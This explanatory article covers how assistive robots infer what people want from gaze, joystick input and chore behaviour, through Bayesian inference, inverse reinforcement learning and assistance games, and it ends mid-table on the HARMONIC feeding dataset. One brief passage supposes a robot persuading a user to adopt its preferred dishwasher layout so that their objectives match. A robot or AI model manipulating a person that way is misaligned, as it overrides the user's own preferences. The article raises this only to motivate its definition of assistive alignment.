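# How assistive robots infer what a person wants from everyday behaviour

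## What an assistive robot has to find out, and from what evidence

Assistive robots include arms that feed people who cannot lift a fork and wheelchairs that steer through crowded rooms. Researchers would also like to build robots that set the table and load the dishwasher. All of these robots have to act on what the person wants, but people rarely state that in full. Researchers in human-robot interaction have therefore tried to infer it from what people do anyway during a task, such as where they look, how they push a joystick, and which objects they move after the robot has placed them.

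Newman (2024), in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that people argue online about the proper way to load a dishwasher, even though many manufacturers print the best layout in the manual. Suppose Ruth sorts by material and puts plastic on the top rack, while Omar sorts by size and starts with the big plates so that more fits in. Newman treats both ways as equally valid. If the robot asks Ruth for her rule, she will say "plastic on top", which works until the robot picks up a wooden spoon, a lunch box too tall for the top rack, or the crystal glasses she got as a wedding present. Ruth knows what to do with each of these when she sees it, but neither she nor Omar could have listed every exception beforehand.

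Even in a simplified version of loading a dishwasher, a robot has a lot to find out. In *Transformers are Adaptable Task Planners*, Jain, Lin and colleagues (2022) built a simulated dishwasher with seven types of dish and two racks. If a preference consists only of which rack to load first and the order in which to load the dish types, there are already 2 × 7! = 10,080 possible preferences.

### Goals, preferences, values and reward functions

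Four words in this subject often stand in for one another, and the dishwasher helps to keep them apart.

A goal is the state a person is trying to reach in the current task. Ruth's goal tonight is to have these particular dishes in particular places in the dishwasher. A preference is a ranking of ways to do the task, or of acceptable end states, and it can hold across many tasks. Ruth prefers to load plastic on the top rack rather than the bottom, and will still prefer this tomorrow when the dishes are different. A value is what a person cares about on reflection. Ruth cares that the wedding glasses survive. If she is tired and wedges one against a frying pan, her action is misleading evidence of that value, though it may be good evidence that she wanted to go to bed.

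A reward function is a rule that scores states or actions by how much the person wants them. In the usual form the robot adds up the scores over the whole task:

$$U = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $R$ is the score. A crude reward function for Ruth might give one point for each plastic item on the top rack in the finished load and subtract five for each glass that touches a pan. A load with six plastic items on top and one glass touching a pan then scores 1, the same as a load with one plastic item on top and no glass touching a pan. Ruth may never have made such a trade-off. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a single number forces every pair of outcomes into a ranking, while people sometimes have no answer to which of two outcomes is better. They add that a preference is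 only an ordering of two options, which people construct from their values and reasons. A robot that learns only the ordering has little basis for deciding how to handle a new kind of object.

A reward function can also represent many different things. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), with minor changes it can represent instructions, expressed intentions, choices, better-informed choices, well-being or values, depending on how the designer learned it. Much of the literature doesn't specify which is meant. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and that 82% let preferences stand in for them. The 79% figure is uncertain, since pairs of annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a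 paper defined the term. The sample also leans towards language models, but values and preferences are conflated in robotics too. Newman's thesis mentions value alignment in its title but mostly infers goals and preferences, and Newman concedes that methods built on behaviour during the task probably lean towards what the person is doing right now.

The difference matters because values can limit preferences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes the two as a hierarchy and cites a proposal under which people may adjust a system to their liking as long as they do not violate the values or rules of their community. The equivalent in Ruth's kitchen would be a robot that follows her habits about plastic but still keeps the crystal away from the pans.

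### Assistance as a relation between person and robot

Newman, Aronson and colleagues (2022), in *Helping People Through Space and Time*, propose treating assistance as a perspective one can take on almost any robot, rather than as a way to sort assistive robots from the rest, since in a broad sense every robot assists somebody. From this perspective, the person alone sets the goal, and the robot chooses its own actions to serve it. A white cane does not fit because it controls neither its actions nor its goal, and a conventional autonomous robot does not fit because it controls both. The robot that loads Ruth's dishwasher may decide which cup to pick up next and how to grip it, but it may not switch to Omar's layout because it judges that layout more efficient.

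Value alignment means making the robot's objective match the objective of the person it serves. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave it a standard formal definition as an assistance game, in which the person and the robot share the person's reward function but only the person knows it. Newman observes that a match alone does not establish whose objective it is. If a robot persuaded Ruth to load by size, its objective would also match hers. The thesis therefore uses the term *assistive* value alignment, in which the robot has to identify the human's preference and carry out that one.

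Newman and colleagues sort assistive systems along three design axes: people, space and time. The people axis concerns anyone present besides the main user. A robot feeding someone in a restaurant can treat the other diners as further people to assist, whose goals count as much as the user's, or only as people it must not bump into. The space axis concerns where the robot has its effect, which may be on the environment, as when it moves a plate; on the person's body, as when it moves an arm; or on the person's mind, as when a headset displays the best route for tidying a room. The time axis concerns whether the robot acts after an explicit command, before one, or while the person is acting. The team based the scheme on a review of over 200 papers, selected from about 1,500 search results, and does not claim that the axes are complete. The time axis matters most for inference, because a robot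 that acts before a command has to guess the person's goal rather than just understand an instruction.

### Two distinctions about evidence

The evidence for a robot's guess about what a person wants can be in situ or ex situ. In situ evidence comes from a person doing the real task. Ex situ evidence comes from elsewhere, typically from a session in which a person watches two recorded robot motions and picks the better one. Researchers have collected such choices for simulated driving and a lunar-lander game, and training on human comparisons has been very successful with large language models.

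The other distinction is about why the person acted. People produce naturalistic behaviour to get the task done, whereas they give a demonstration to teach the robot. The two distinctions are independent, since a demonstration that Ruth gives in her own kitchen with her own dishes is in situ but not naturalistic. Corrections are a borderline case. When Ruth moves a mug that the robot has put on the wrong rack, she is responding to the robot, but she is also putting the mug where she wants it, and Newman counts this as naturalistic.

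People behave differently when they are teaching a task than when they are just doing it. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, built a mathematical model of how a good teacher would perform a task for a learner, and in two experiments people who were showing a task changed their behaviour in the way the model predicted. Standard algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, which infer a reward function from observed behaviour, also learned better from people who were showing a task than from people who were just doing it. A robot that learns from ordinary behaviour may therefore get less information from each performance of a task than a robot that is being taught.

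Newman argues for naturalistic in situ evidence mainly because it is easy to collect. People do chores every day whether or not a robot is watching, so there is a lot of behaviour to record, and recording it asks little or nothing extra of them. The behaviour is also goal-directed, so it is evidence of what the person wants. A full demonstration takes extra effort. To show the robot how to load the dishwasher, Ruth has to load it herself, so the robot saves her no work that time. She would also have to repeat the lesson whenever her kitchen or her preference changed.

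Ex situ comparisons have a different drawback in that they require many questions. Suppose a robot asked Ruth yes-or-no questions about the 10,080 preferences in the toy dishwasher. Even if each answer ruled out half of those that remained, the robot would need about fourteen questions. Watching her load one dish of each type would reveal her preference in a single evening, provided that it really has this simple form and that she follows it that night. Newman also objects that what people choose in an abstract comparison may not be what they want when they are standing at the sink, and that answers researchers collected beforehand cannot reflect a preference that changes while person and robot work together. How often comparisons and behaviour indicate different preferences has to be measured, and will vary by chore.

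However, naturalistic behaviour is noisy. People glance at things they do not want, and joysticks wobble. It is also ambiguous, and better sensors would not change that. When Ruth puts a small blue plastic cup on the top rack, her action fits "plastic on top", "small things on top", "cups on top" and "blue things on top" equally well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges. A liking for apples would explain this, but so would a utility function (a more general relative of the reward function) that assigns 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases. Behaviour alone cannot rule out the second explanation, absurd as it is. Every method of inference therefore has to assume something about what people are likely to want and how they act on it.

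Behaviour also doesn't show whether a person rejected an alternative or never considered it. Say Ruth has always washed her crystal by hand and has never noticed that her dishwasher has a programme for delicate glass. A robot that watched her for a year could not tell whether she had rejected the programme or didn't know it existed, but it could find out by asking one question. This seems the most serious of the three limitations, because more observation of the same kind does not reduce it.

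### A chore as a rearrangement problem

To reason about any of this, a robot needs a description of the chore that a program can work with. The usual one comes from Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Rearrangement*, who proposed a common task for research on robots and simulated agents: given a physical environment, bring it into a specified state. Their examples include setting a table and loading a dishwasher. The problem has an initial state $s_0$, which here is the dirty dishes on the counter, and a set $S^*$ of acceptable end states. It is a set because Ruth does not mind which of two identical mugs stands on the left. A goal-specification function $\phi$ then produces the goal that the robot receives:

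$$g = \phi(s_0, S^*)$$

The robot has to get from $s_0$ to any state in $S^*$, using only $g$ and what its sensors pick up.

In Batra and colleagues' version, someone gives the robot the goal specification $g$. It may be a list of coordinates, a photograph of the finished table, a sentence, a set of logical conditions such as "plate on table", or a chance to look round the room while it is tidy. They note that a sentence usually fits several end states, and that a photograph doesn't show objects that are out of view. Newman instead leaves the specification with the person, who decides which end states are acceptable and which goal to pursue. The robot learns about both only by watching what the person does. How much it must infer depends on the task, and the thesis uses two kinds of task.

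| Part of the problem | Eating with a robot arm | Setting a table or loading a dishwasher |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The robot can observe it | The robot can observe it |
| Acceptable end states | The robot knows them: arm positions that reach one of three marshmallows | Only the person knows them |
| Rule that picks the goal | The person chooses one marshmallow beforehand | Only the person knows it |
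| Goal | The robot must infer which of the three | The robot must infer it from an enormous range |

The two columns differ greatly. With three marshmallows, the robot can keep a probability for each and update it as the joystick moves. There is no such list for chores, which Newman describes as open-vocabulary, meaning that no fixed catalogue covers the objects a household may contain, and as dependent on sequence, since the order in which objects go in can matter.

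The formulation also has trouble with sequence. Batra and colleagues don't specify the states between the start and the end, yet some preferences concern only those states. In the simulated dishwasher of Jain and colleagues, two people who load the racks in opposite orders can finish with identically loaded machines. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a recent benchmark for personalised robot manipulation, lists 37 preferences, of which 22 fall under motion and skill, such as keeping away from the stove, picking an object up by its handle, or pushing it instead of lifting it. Most of those would not show in the final arrangement. One solution is to include the relevant history in the state, so that the final state records that the top rack was loaded first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that ordinary reward functions need the same change before they can express preferences that extend over time. Newman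 does this in part, recording the order in which a person placed the objects but not the exact path of the robot's arm. Batra and colleagues also deliberately excluded cloth, liquids and cutting, so a robot that folds towels or chops onions needs a different description of its task.

### The claim of Newman's thesis

Newman argues that robotic assistance is a process of value alignment, and that a robot can carry it out during the task by observing naturally occurring, goal-directed behaviour. The thesis supports this argument with five contributions. The first defines assistive robotics as an alignment problem, using the axes of people, space and time. The second is a dataset of eye gaze, joystick movements and other signals from people who ate with the help of a robot arm. The third uses that dataset to examine whether a model trained on many people works for each individual, or whether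 the robot must keep adapting to its current user. The fourth uses vision-language models, large pretrained models that take in images and text and produce text, to predict how a person would lay a table from examples of that person's earlier arrangements. The fifth is a method by which a robot starts from a model of many people's preferences and keeps adjusting it to one person, using the corrections that person makes while they work together.

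## Inferring a goal from actions

Suppose Leo, who cannot lift a fork, is using a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of three morsels on a plate. Morsel A lies to his left, B straight ahead and C to his right. He has picked one without telling the robot which, and he pushes the joystick left. The push is evidence for A, but hands slip. How far it should move the robot's belief depends on how likely each morsel was beforehand, and on how likely Leo would be to push left if he wanted each of them. Bayes' rule combines the two:

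$$P(g \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

Here $P(g)$ is the prior, the robot's probability for goal $g$ before the push, and $P(a \mid g)$ is the likelihood, the probability that someone with goal $g$ would take action $a$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

The prior is the easy part. If the robot knows nothing about Leo's tastes, each morsel starts at one third. The likelihood is harder, because it requires a model of how people choose actions. A designer could assume that people always take the best action for their goal, but then a single slip would reduce the true goal to zero, and no later evidence could bring it back, since zero times anything is zero. The usual choice is a noisily rational model, in which people take better actions more often:

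$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{-\beta\, c(a,g)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta\, c(a',g)}}$$

Here $c(a,g)$ is how much worse action $a$ is than the best available action for someone with goal $g$. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person avoids worse actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely whatever the goal, and when β is large the person almost always takes the best one. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes the formula as a common case of the Luce choice rule, a well-established model of human decisions in psychology and econometrics.

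Say the extra costs for Leo are these:

| If he wants | Push left | Push forward | Push right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With β = 1, the weights for someone who wants A are $e^0 = 1$ for left, $e^{-1} = 0.37$ for forward and $e^{-2} = 0.14$ for right. They add up to 1.50, so a person who wants A pushes left with probability 1/1.50, or 0.67. The same calculation gives 0.21 for B and 0.09 for C. The priors are equal and cancel, so the robot divides each of these numbers by their sum, 0.97. It now gives A 69%, B 22% and C 9%. If Leo pushes left again and the costs have not changed, the robot multiplies these new probabilities by the same likelihoods and again divides by the sum.

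| What Leo does | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One push left | 1 | 69% | 22% | 9% |
| Two pushes left | 1 | 89% | 9% | 2% |
| One push left | 0.25 | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| One push left, then one right | 1 | 36% | 27% | 36% |

β makes a large difference. At 0.25, Leo would have to push left four times before the robot was as sure of A as it is after one push at β = 1. At β = 5, a single push would put A above 99%. That suits someone with a steady hand, but if Leo has a tremor, the arm will set off towards the wrong morsel whenever his hand slips. The prior matters too. If Leo has chosen C at three meals out of four and the other two equally often, one push left at β = 1 gives A only 47%, with C close behind at 38%.

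In the last row of the table, after one push each way, the robot ranks the middle morsel last, although most onlookers would probably guess that Leo wants it. If he wants A, one push was ideal and the other was a bad mistake, which gives 0.67 × 0.09, or 0.060. If he wants B, the middle morsel, both pushes were moderate mistakes, which gives 0.21 × 0.21, or only 0.045. The formula treats the error in each push as independent, and it has no term for a shaky hand or for a person who overshoots and then steers back.

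### From a list of goals to weights on features

Leo's robot could do this calculation because it had a list of three goals. Nobody can write such a list for household chores, so a robot has to describe what people do in terms of features and learn how much each feature matters to them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the classic method. It assumes that the reward for a course of action ζ is a weighted sum of its features, $\theta \cdot f_\zeta$, where $f_\zeta$ lists the amount of each feature in ζ and θ lists the weights.

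Recovering θ from behaviour is an ill-posed problem, because many different weights make the same behaviour optimal. If all the weights are zero, everything a person could do is equally good, so this explains any behaviour at all. An earlier approach was to look for a model of the person that produces the same average feature counts as the person does. Many models pass that test too, and some of them favour particular courses of action for no reason in the data. Ziebart and colleagues therefore pick the model with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself least beyond matching the counts. It turns out to have a familiar form:

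$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

$Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula is the joystick rule applied to a whole course of action instead of a single push. To find the weights, the robot starts with a guess, calculates the feature counts that guess predicts, and compares them with the counts from what the person did. It raises the weight of any feature that appears more often than predicted and lowers the weight of any that appears less often, until the counts match. When actions have predictable results, this procedure cannot get stuck on weights that fit the person's behaviour less well than others would.

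Ruth loads ten plastic items into her dishwasher and puts eight on the top rack. The robot's model has a single feature, which equals 1 when a plastic item goes on the top rack. A weight of 0 predicts five items on top, so the robot raises the weight θ until the predicted probability of the top rack, $e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$, reaches 0.8, which happens at θ = 1.39. The robot can then apply this weight to a plastic lunch box it has never seen. But if all ten items were also small, and "small things on top" were a second feature, the data would determine only the sum of the two weights, 1.39, and not how to divide it between them. The size of the weight is also ambiguous because it includes β, so a strong preference that Ruth follows carelessly could produce the same weight as a mild one that she follows carefully.

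Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on taxi drivers' ordinary work. For twelve weeks they collected GPS traces from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They described routes by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They trained the method on a fifth of the usable trips, then used it to predict the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route gave 72.4%, and a model that scores one turn at a time, like the joystick rule, gave 77.3%. The advantage over the turn-by-turn model is small, though statistically significant. The method learned one set of feature weights for all the drivers, so the result does not establish how well it would capture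 one driver's habits.

A model that scores one action at a time can give equally good routes different probabilities. The team illustrates this with three equally good routes that start at a fork, where one branch is a route of its own and the other splits again into two. A turn-by-turn model gives the lone route 50% and the other two 25% each, while the maximum entropy model gives each a third. A robot that scored one action at a time would show the same distortion when watching a chore in which some early choices leave more options open than others.

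The 2008 method handles chance events only approximately, by assuming they have little effect on what people do. A later version, maximum causal entropy, drops that assumption and models each choice as depending only on what has happened so far. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls it the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning. Newman also builds on the maximum entropy approach to infer preferences from what people do during a chore.

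### The assistance game

In all of this the robot only watches. An assistive robot also acts, and because the person knows this, they have a reason to behave differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the assistance game partly for this reason. They also point out that a robot would be a poor assistant if it adopted the reward function it inferred. After watching someone get their morning coffee, it would learn to want coffee itself, when it should learn to make coffee for that person.

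The game starts with a random draw of the reward parameters θ from a distribution that both players know. Only the person sees θ. At each step, both players see the state of the world, each chooses an action, and both receive the same reward, which depends on θ. Teaching and learning bring no bonus of their own, but they still help because a robot that knows more about θ gets more reward for both players.

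Finding the best pair of strategies for two players with private information is in general extremely hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the assistance game is easier, because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other does not. The two players can be replaced with an imaginary coordinator, who sees what both of them see and gives the person a rule of the form "if θ is this, do that". This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard type of problem in which a single actor has to plan without seeing part of the state. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. An optimal robot therefore needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ. Leo's robot can forget the individual pushes as long as it keeps the figures 69, 22 and 9.

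However, the coordinator is fictional. The result describes the best a person and a robot could do if they agreed on their strategies before the person learned θ, but nobody can program Ruth to follow her part of such an agreement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the theory may still help in training people to be better teachers.

They also proved that a person who acts as if alone can do worse than one who takes the robot's inference into account. In their example, a woman values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. Alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that expects her to act as if alone infers from two staples only that θ is below 0.5. It takes the average, 0.25,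 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she has no preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on the items she makes but gains 4.1 on those the robot makes. Making one of each is better for her whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

They then tested the effect in a larger simulation. A simulated person steered a robot across a grid with areas of higher and lower reward, and the robot inferred the rewards with the maximum entropy method. A person acting as if alone went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. A person who chose the path for its effect on the robot also visited the other good areas. Over 500 random reward functions, this gave the robot a better estimate on every measure the team used. The robot did best when it assumed that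 the person was fairly reliable but not perfect. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour. If it expected perfection, many reward functions predicted the same path, so it could not tell them apart.

Assistance games long remained small because larger ones required too much computation. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies had used about ten possible reward parameters or fewer, in small grid worlds with goals such as collecting lemons. Its own simulated environment has about $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with the toy dishwasher's 10,080 possible preferences. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies games in which the person and assistant meet repeatedly, and gives efficient algorithms by which both can learn near-optimal strategies. This result is still difficult to apply in real kitchens because people there do not follow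 an algorithm.

In his thesis, Newman formalises household chores as an assistance game but then simplifies the game. Because the robot's designer cannot control the person's behaviour, Newman treats it as given and plans only for the robot. The remaining planning problem is still too hard to solve exactly, so he uses an approximation. The simplified model also leaves out the person's incentive to teach the robot. Whether that is a loss depends on how much the incentive changes people's behaviour.

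### Doing a task and showing it

Ho and colleagues modelled the difference in two steps. They first assume that a person who is just doing a task follows the noisily rational rule, and that an observer applies Bayes' rule to what that person does. A person who is showing the task to the observer then picks a path $j$ according to how strongly it would point the observer to the true reward function $R$:

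$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

A higher α means that the person picks the most informative path more consistently. Suppose Leo's plate held only two morsels, one ahead to the left and one ahead to the right. To reach the left one, he could move left and then forward, or forward and then left. Both routes are equally long, so if he is just eating, he has no reason to prefer either. But moving forward first is consistent with wanting either morsel, and moving left first is consistent only with wanting the left one, so he should go left first if he is showing the robot what he wants. Ho and colleagues prove this for a small grid with the same layout.

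They then tested whether people behave this way. In their first experiment, 59 people recruited online moved across a grid towards one of three squares. Some, the "doing" group, earned a bonus for reaching the right square. Others, the "showing" group, earned it if a partner who would see their moves without knowing the goal did well afterwards. For the two squares where the model predicted a difference, the showing group took the more informative route on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the doing group. So many people gave extra clues even though the partner could have identified the goal from the final square alone. The model predicted no difference for the third square, but the showing group swerved more often on the way there, perhaps to make clear that they were heading directly for it.

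In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles on the way to a goal. Each of the three colours was either safe or lost the player two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. All participants knew which colours were safe. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. People who were demonstrating it wandered over several safe colours and went back and forth between them. On average, they returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times, against 0.10 times in the other group. These detours lost them no points, and the two groups won about the same number. People would probably demonstrate less if each extra step took effort, as it does when carrying a stack of plates.

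The performer's behaviour seems to matter more than the observer's interpretation of it. In *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), new participants watched paths from the coloured-tile task and judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high when the path came from someone who was showing which colours were safe. Telling observers that the person was trying to communicate multiplied the odds by only 1.14.

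Fisac and colleagues model the person as pedagogic, choosing actions partly for what the robot will learn from them, and the robot as pragmatic, interpreting each action as the choice of such a person. In their simulated kitchen, a person wants to make soup, but the robot initially expects salad. Both recipes need tomatoes and toasted bread, but only salad needs spinach. The person waits on the second turn. A literal robot, which assumes the person acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, fails to infer what the person wants. A pragmatic robot infers that the person wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach.

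With four possible recipes, the success rates were as follows:

| How reliably the person chooses | Person acts as if alone, literal robot | Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

These gains are large, but Fisac and colleagues calculated them with simulated people who, in both columns, behave exactly as the robot assumes. In a real kitchen, the person may have paused because the phone rang, and the pragmatic robot would still conclude that they wanted soup. Fisac and colleagues also note that a signal can have more than one stable meaning. Pressing a blue button could mean "fetch the red object", and this would work as well as the obvious convention if both the person and the robot knew it. A person and a robot who have never met would have to settle on the same convention.

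### When the person is not teaching

A robot in a home will often not know whether a person is showing it something or just getting on with the job. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse, reading a teacher literally or reading someone who is not teaching as a teacher. Their answer holds for any game in which person and robot share the same payoff $U$. Write $H_L$ and $H_P$ for the literal and the pedagogic person, and $R_L$ and $R_P$ for the literal and the pragmatic robot. Then

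$$U(H_P,R_P) \ge U(H_P,R_L) \ge U(H_L,R_L) \ge U(H_L,R_P)$$

The proof uses only the definitions. The left inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is the best possible partner for a pedagogic person, so a literal robot cannot do better. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The right one holds because the literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal person. Treating an ordinary person as a teacher therefore ranks last on every task.

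The proof assumes that the robot's model of each kind of person is correct. To see what happens when it isn't, Milli and Dragan took the paths from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment and had both robots infer which colours were safe. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were showing it. More surprisingly, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal one even with people who were showing the task, though the difference was not significant.

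Part of the reason is that not everyone told to teach does so. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those told to teach it. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop is too small to explain the result with real people, who must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified. All of this rests on 58 people and one game with coloured tiles, which is weak evidence for a general rule about robots.

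Milli and Dragan found that a more accurate model of the person made no difference in their data, and they prove that it can make inference worse. In their example, a person has one of two goals and can take three actions, only one of which fits both goals. The first model gets the frequency of every action right, including the ambiguous one, which is equally common under either goal. The second model wrongly makes the ambiguous action twice as likely under one goal as under the other. But two of the three ambiguous actions in the data happen to come from people with the goal it favours, so the mistake points to the right goal more often than the wrong one. The first model gives the observed actions four times the probability that the second does, yet the second is better at recovering the goals, because only the ambiguous action leaves the goal in doubt. The taxi study calls for the same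 caution, because it tested how well the method predicted routes, not whether its weights matched what the drivers cared about.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pragmatic robot by pointing to a limit on the literal one. Person and robot are building one of two shapes, and each has one block left to place. One shape needs both blocks at the side. The other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wants the first shape would always do this, and someone who wants the second would do it half the time, so even if the robot assumes a perfectly rational person, its belief in the first shape can rise only from $b$ to

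$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ was 20%, it rises to 33%. The robot still expects the second shape and puts its own block on top, and no move by the person could have prevented this. Raising β does not help. A pragmatic robot avoids this problem by reasoning that someone who wanted the second shape would have signalled it by starting on top, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. Lazarski and Fisac argue that this makes the robot easier to steer even if its model of the person is inaccurate.

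Their example does not support this for people who are not signalling. Suppose that 20% of people want the first shape and that nobody considers the robot when placing blocks. The literal robot then gets it wrong for that 20%. The pragmatic robot serves them correctly, but it misreads the half of the other 80% who happen to start at the side, so it fails 40% of the time, twice as often as the literal robot. When people do signal, it never fails. Lazarski and Fisac used computed examples and no human participants, so it is unknown how many people would signal this way.

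The literal reading therefore seems the better default for a robot that learns from naturalistic behaviour, and Newman's simplification in effect adopts it. The robot can still benefit when someone starts to teach. Standard inverse reinforcement learning is a literal method, and it learned more from Ho and colleagues' participants when they were showing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to gradually start teaching on their own, as they notice what the robot picks up on.

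The drawback of the literal reading is that the robot learns nothing from some actions. After Ruth puts away her small blue plastic cup, for instance, Bayes' rule leaves the relative odds of "plastic on top" and "small things on top" unchanged at any value of β. The robot has to wait until she puts away something large and plastic, or ask her.

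## Gaze, joystick movements and other signals people give while working

So far Leo's robot has used only his joystick pushes to infer which morsel he wants. But while he steers, he also looks at the morsels, his forearm tenses and his posture shifts. Sensors can record all of these signals, and the robot can apply Bayes' rule to any of them if it has at least a rough model of how people tend to look, push or lean when they want a given morsel.

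### What each signal carries

Interest in gaze comes from studies of people working with their own hands. Land, Mennie and Rusted (1999), in *The roles of vision and eye movements in the control of activities*, recorded people's eye movements with a head-mounted camera while they made tea. In everyday tasks, the eyes typically reach an object 500 to 600 milliseconds before the hand does, and they rarely rest on anything irrelevant. Aronson and Admoni (2022), in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, cite a study of sandwich-making in which people looked at the target on 87% of their reaches. When people have to count backwards in threes as they work, their eyes lead their hands by less time and stray more often to things they do not need.

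People look around differently when they do a task through a robot. In *Eye-Hand Behavior in Human-Robot Shared Manipulation*, Aronson, Santini and colleagues (2018) had 24 able-bodied people steer a robot arm towards a piece of food. People kept checking the robot's hand while it travelled, though not while it rotated. Their gaze also followed different patterns when they only watched the robot do the task. Only 36% of the trials had recordings good enough to pass the team's quality filter.

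Inexperience may explain part of the difference. The Flanagan Lab's *Eye hand coordination during motor learning* describes people learning to move a cursor with an unfamiliar control. Their gaze follows the cursor at first, and goes straight to the next target only after considerable practice. If learning to control a robot arm is similar, gaze will be least informative with new users. But experience can also make gaze less informative, since people who remember where everything is may not need to look at their goal.

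A joystick movement shows which direction the person wants the robot to move now. A robot's hand can move along three axes and rotate about three, but a joystick has only two axes. The usual solution is modal control, in which the joystick controls two of the six movements at a time and a button switches to the next pair. Even within a mode, participants in the 2018 study mostly pushed along one axis at a time. The robot can infer from a push to the left that Leo wants to go left now, but not that he will also want the fork tilted ten seconds later.

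Other signals are less specific. Muscle sensors can indicate what someone is trying to do with a hand, and posture can suggest which task they are doing. Pupils widen with mental effort, as they did in the 2018 study when people used the joystick, but the robot can't infer from this which morsel Leo wants.

### Natural gaze and gaze commands

*Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes implicit from explicit gaze input. With implicit input, the robot interprets naturalistic behaviour, the looks that people would make anyway. With explicit input, people use their gaze to command the robot, for example by looking at a cup for a set time or at buttons on a screen.

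In an explicit system, a long look at the cup means "bring me this", but in natural gaze it may mean that Leo wants the cup or that he is trying not to knock it over. People can also start using their gaze deliberately once they notice that the robot reacts to it. In *ASHA* (2022), a study of gaze-controlled assistance, several users reported exaggerating their gaze to correct the robot.

### The HARMONIC dataset

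*HARMONIC* (Newman, Aronson and colleagues, 2018) is a dataset of people eating with the help of a robot arm, recorded to study natural gaze and control together. The team recruited 24 people in Pittsburgh, 13 women and 11 men, none of whom had used the arm in this kind of study before. Seventeen were aged 18 to 24.

Each participant used a two-axis joystick to steer a fork above one of three marshmallows on a plate. A short press of the joystick's button switched between modes, and a long press ended the steering. The robot then lowered the fork by itself, speared the marshmallow if the fork was in the right place, and moved the fork towards the participant's mouth. After five minutes of practice, everyone did five trials at each of four levels of assistance, in an order that varied between participants. The team recorded 480 trials, about five hours in total.

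The robot inferred the goal from the joystick with a maximum entropy method and calculated a helpful movement $a$. It then mixed this with the person's own command $u$:

$$a_{\text{applied}} = (1-\gamma)\,u + \gamma\,a$$

At γ = 0 the person had full control, and at γ = 1 the robot moved by itself and used the joystick only to infer the person's goal. The two levels in between were 0.33 and 0.67. If Leo pushed left at full speed while the robot's own command was to go forward at full speed, then at γ = 0.33 the fork would move left at 67% of full speed and forward at 33%. The robot calculated its help even at γ = 0, but didn't use it. The dataset includes the probability the robot assigned to each marshmallow, so researchers can compare a new prediction method with the joystick method on the same trials.

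The sensors did not all work equally well. These are the shares of the expected data that the team obtained, as Newman reports them in the thesis:

| Signal | Sensor | Data obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | Two infrared cameras on a glasses frame | 95% (left eye), 92% (right eye) |
| The participant's view | Outward-facing camera on the same frame | 99% |
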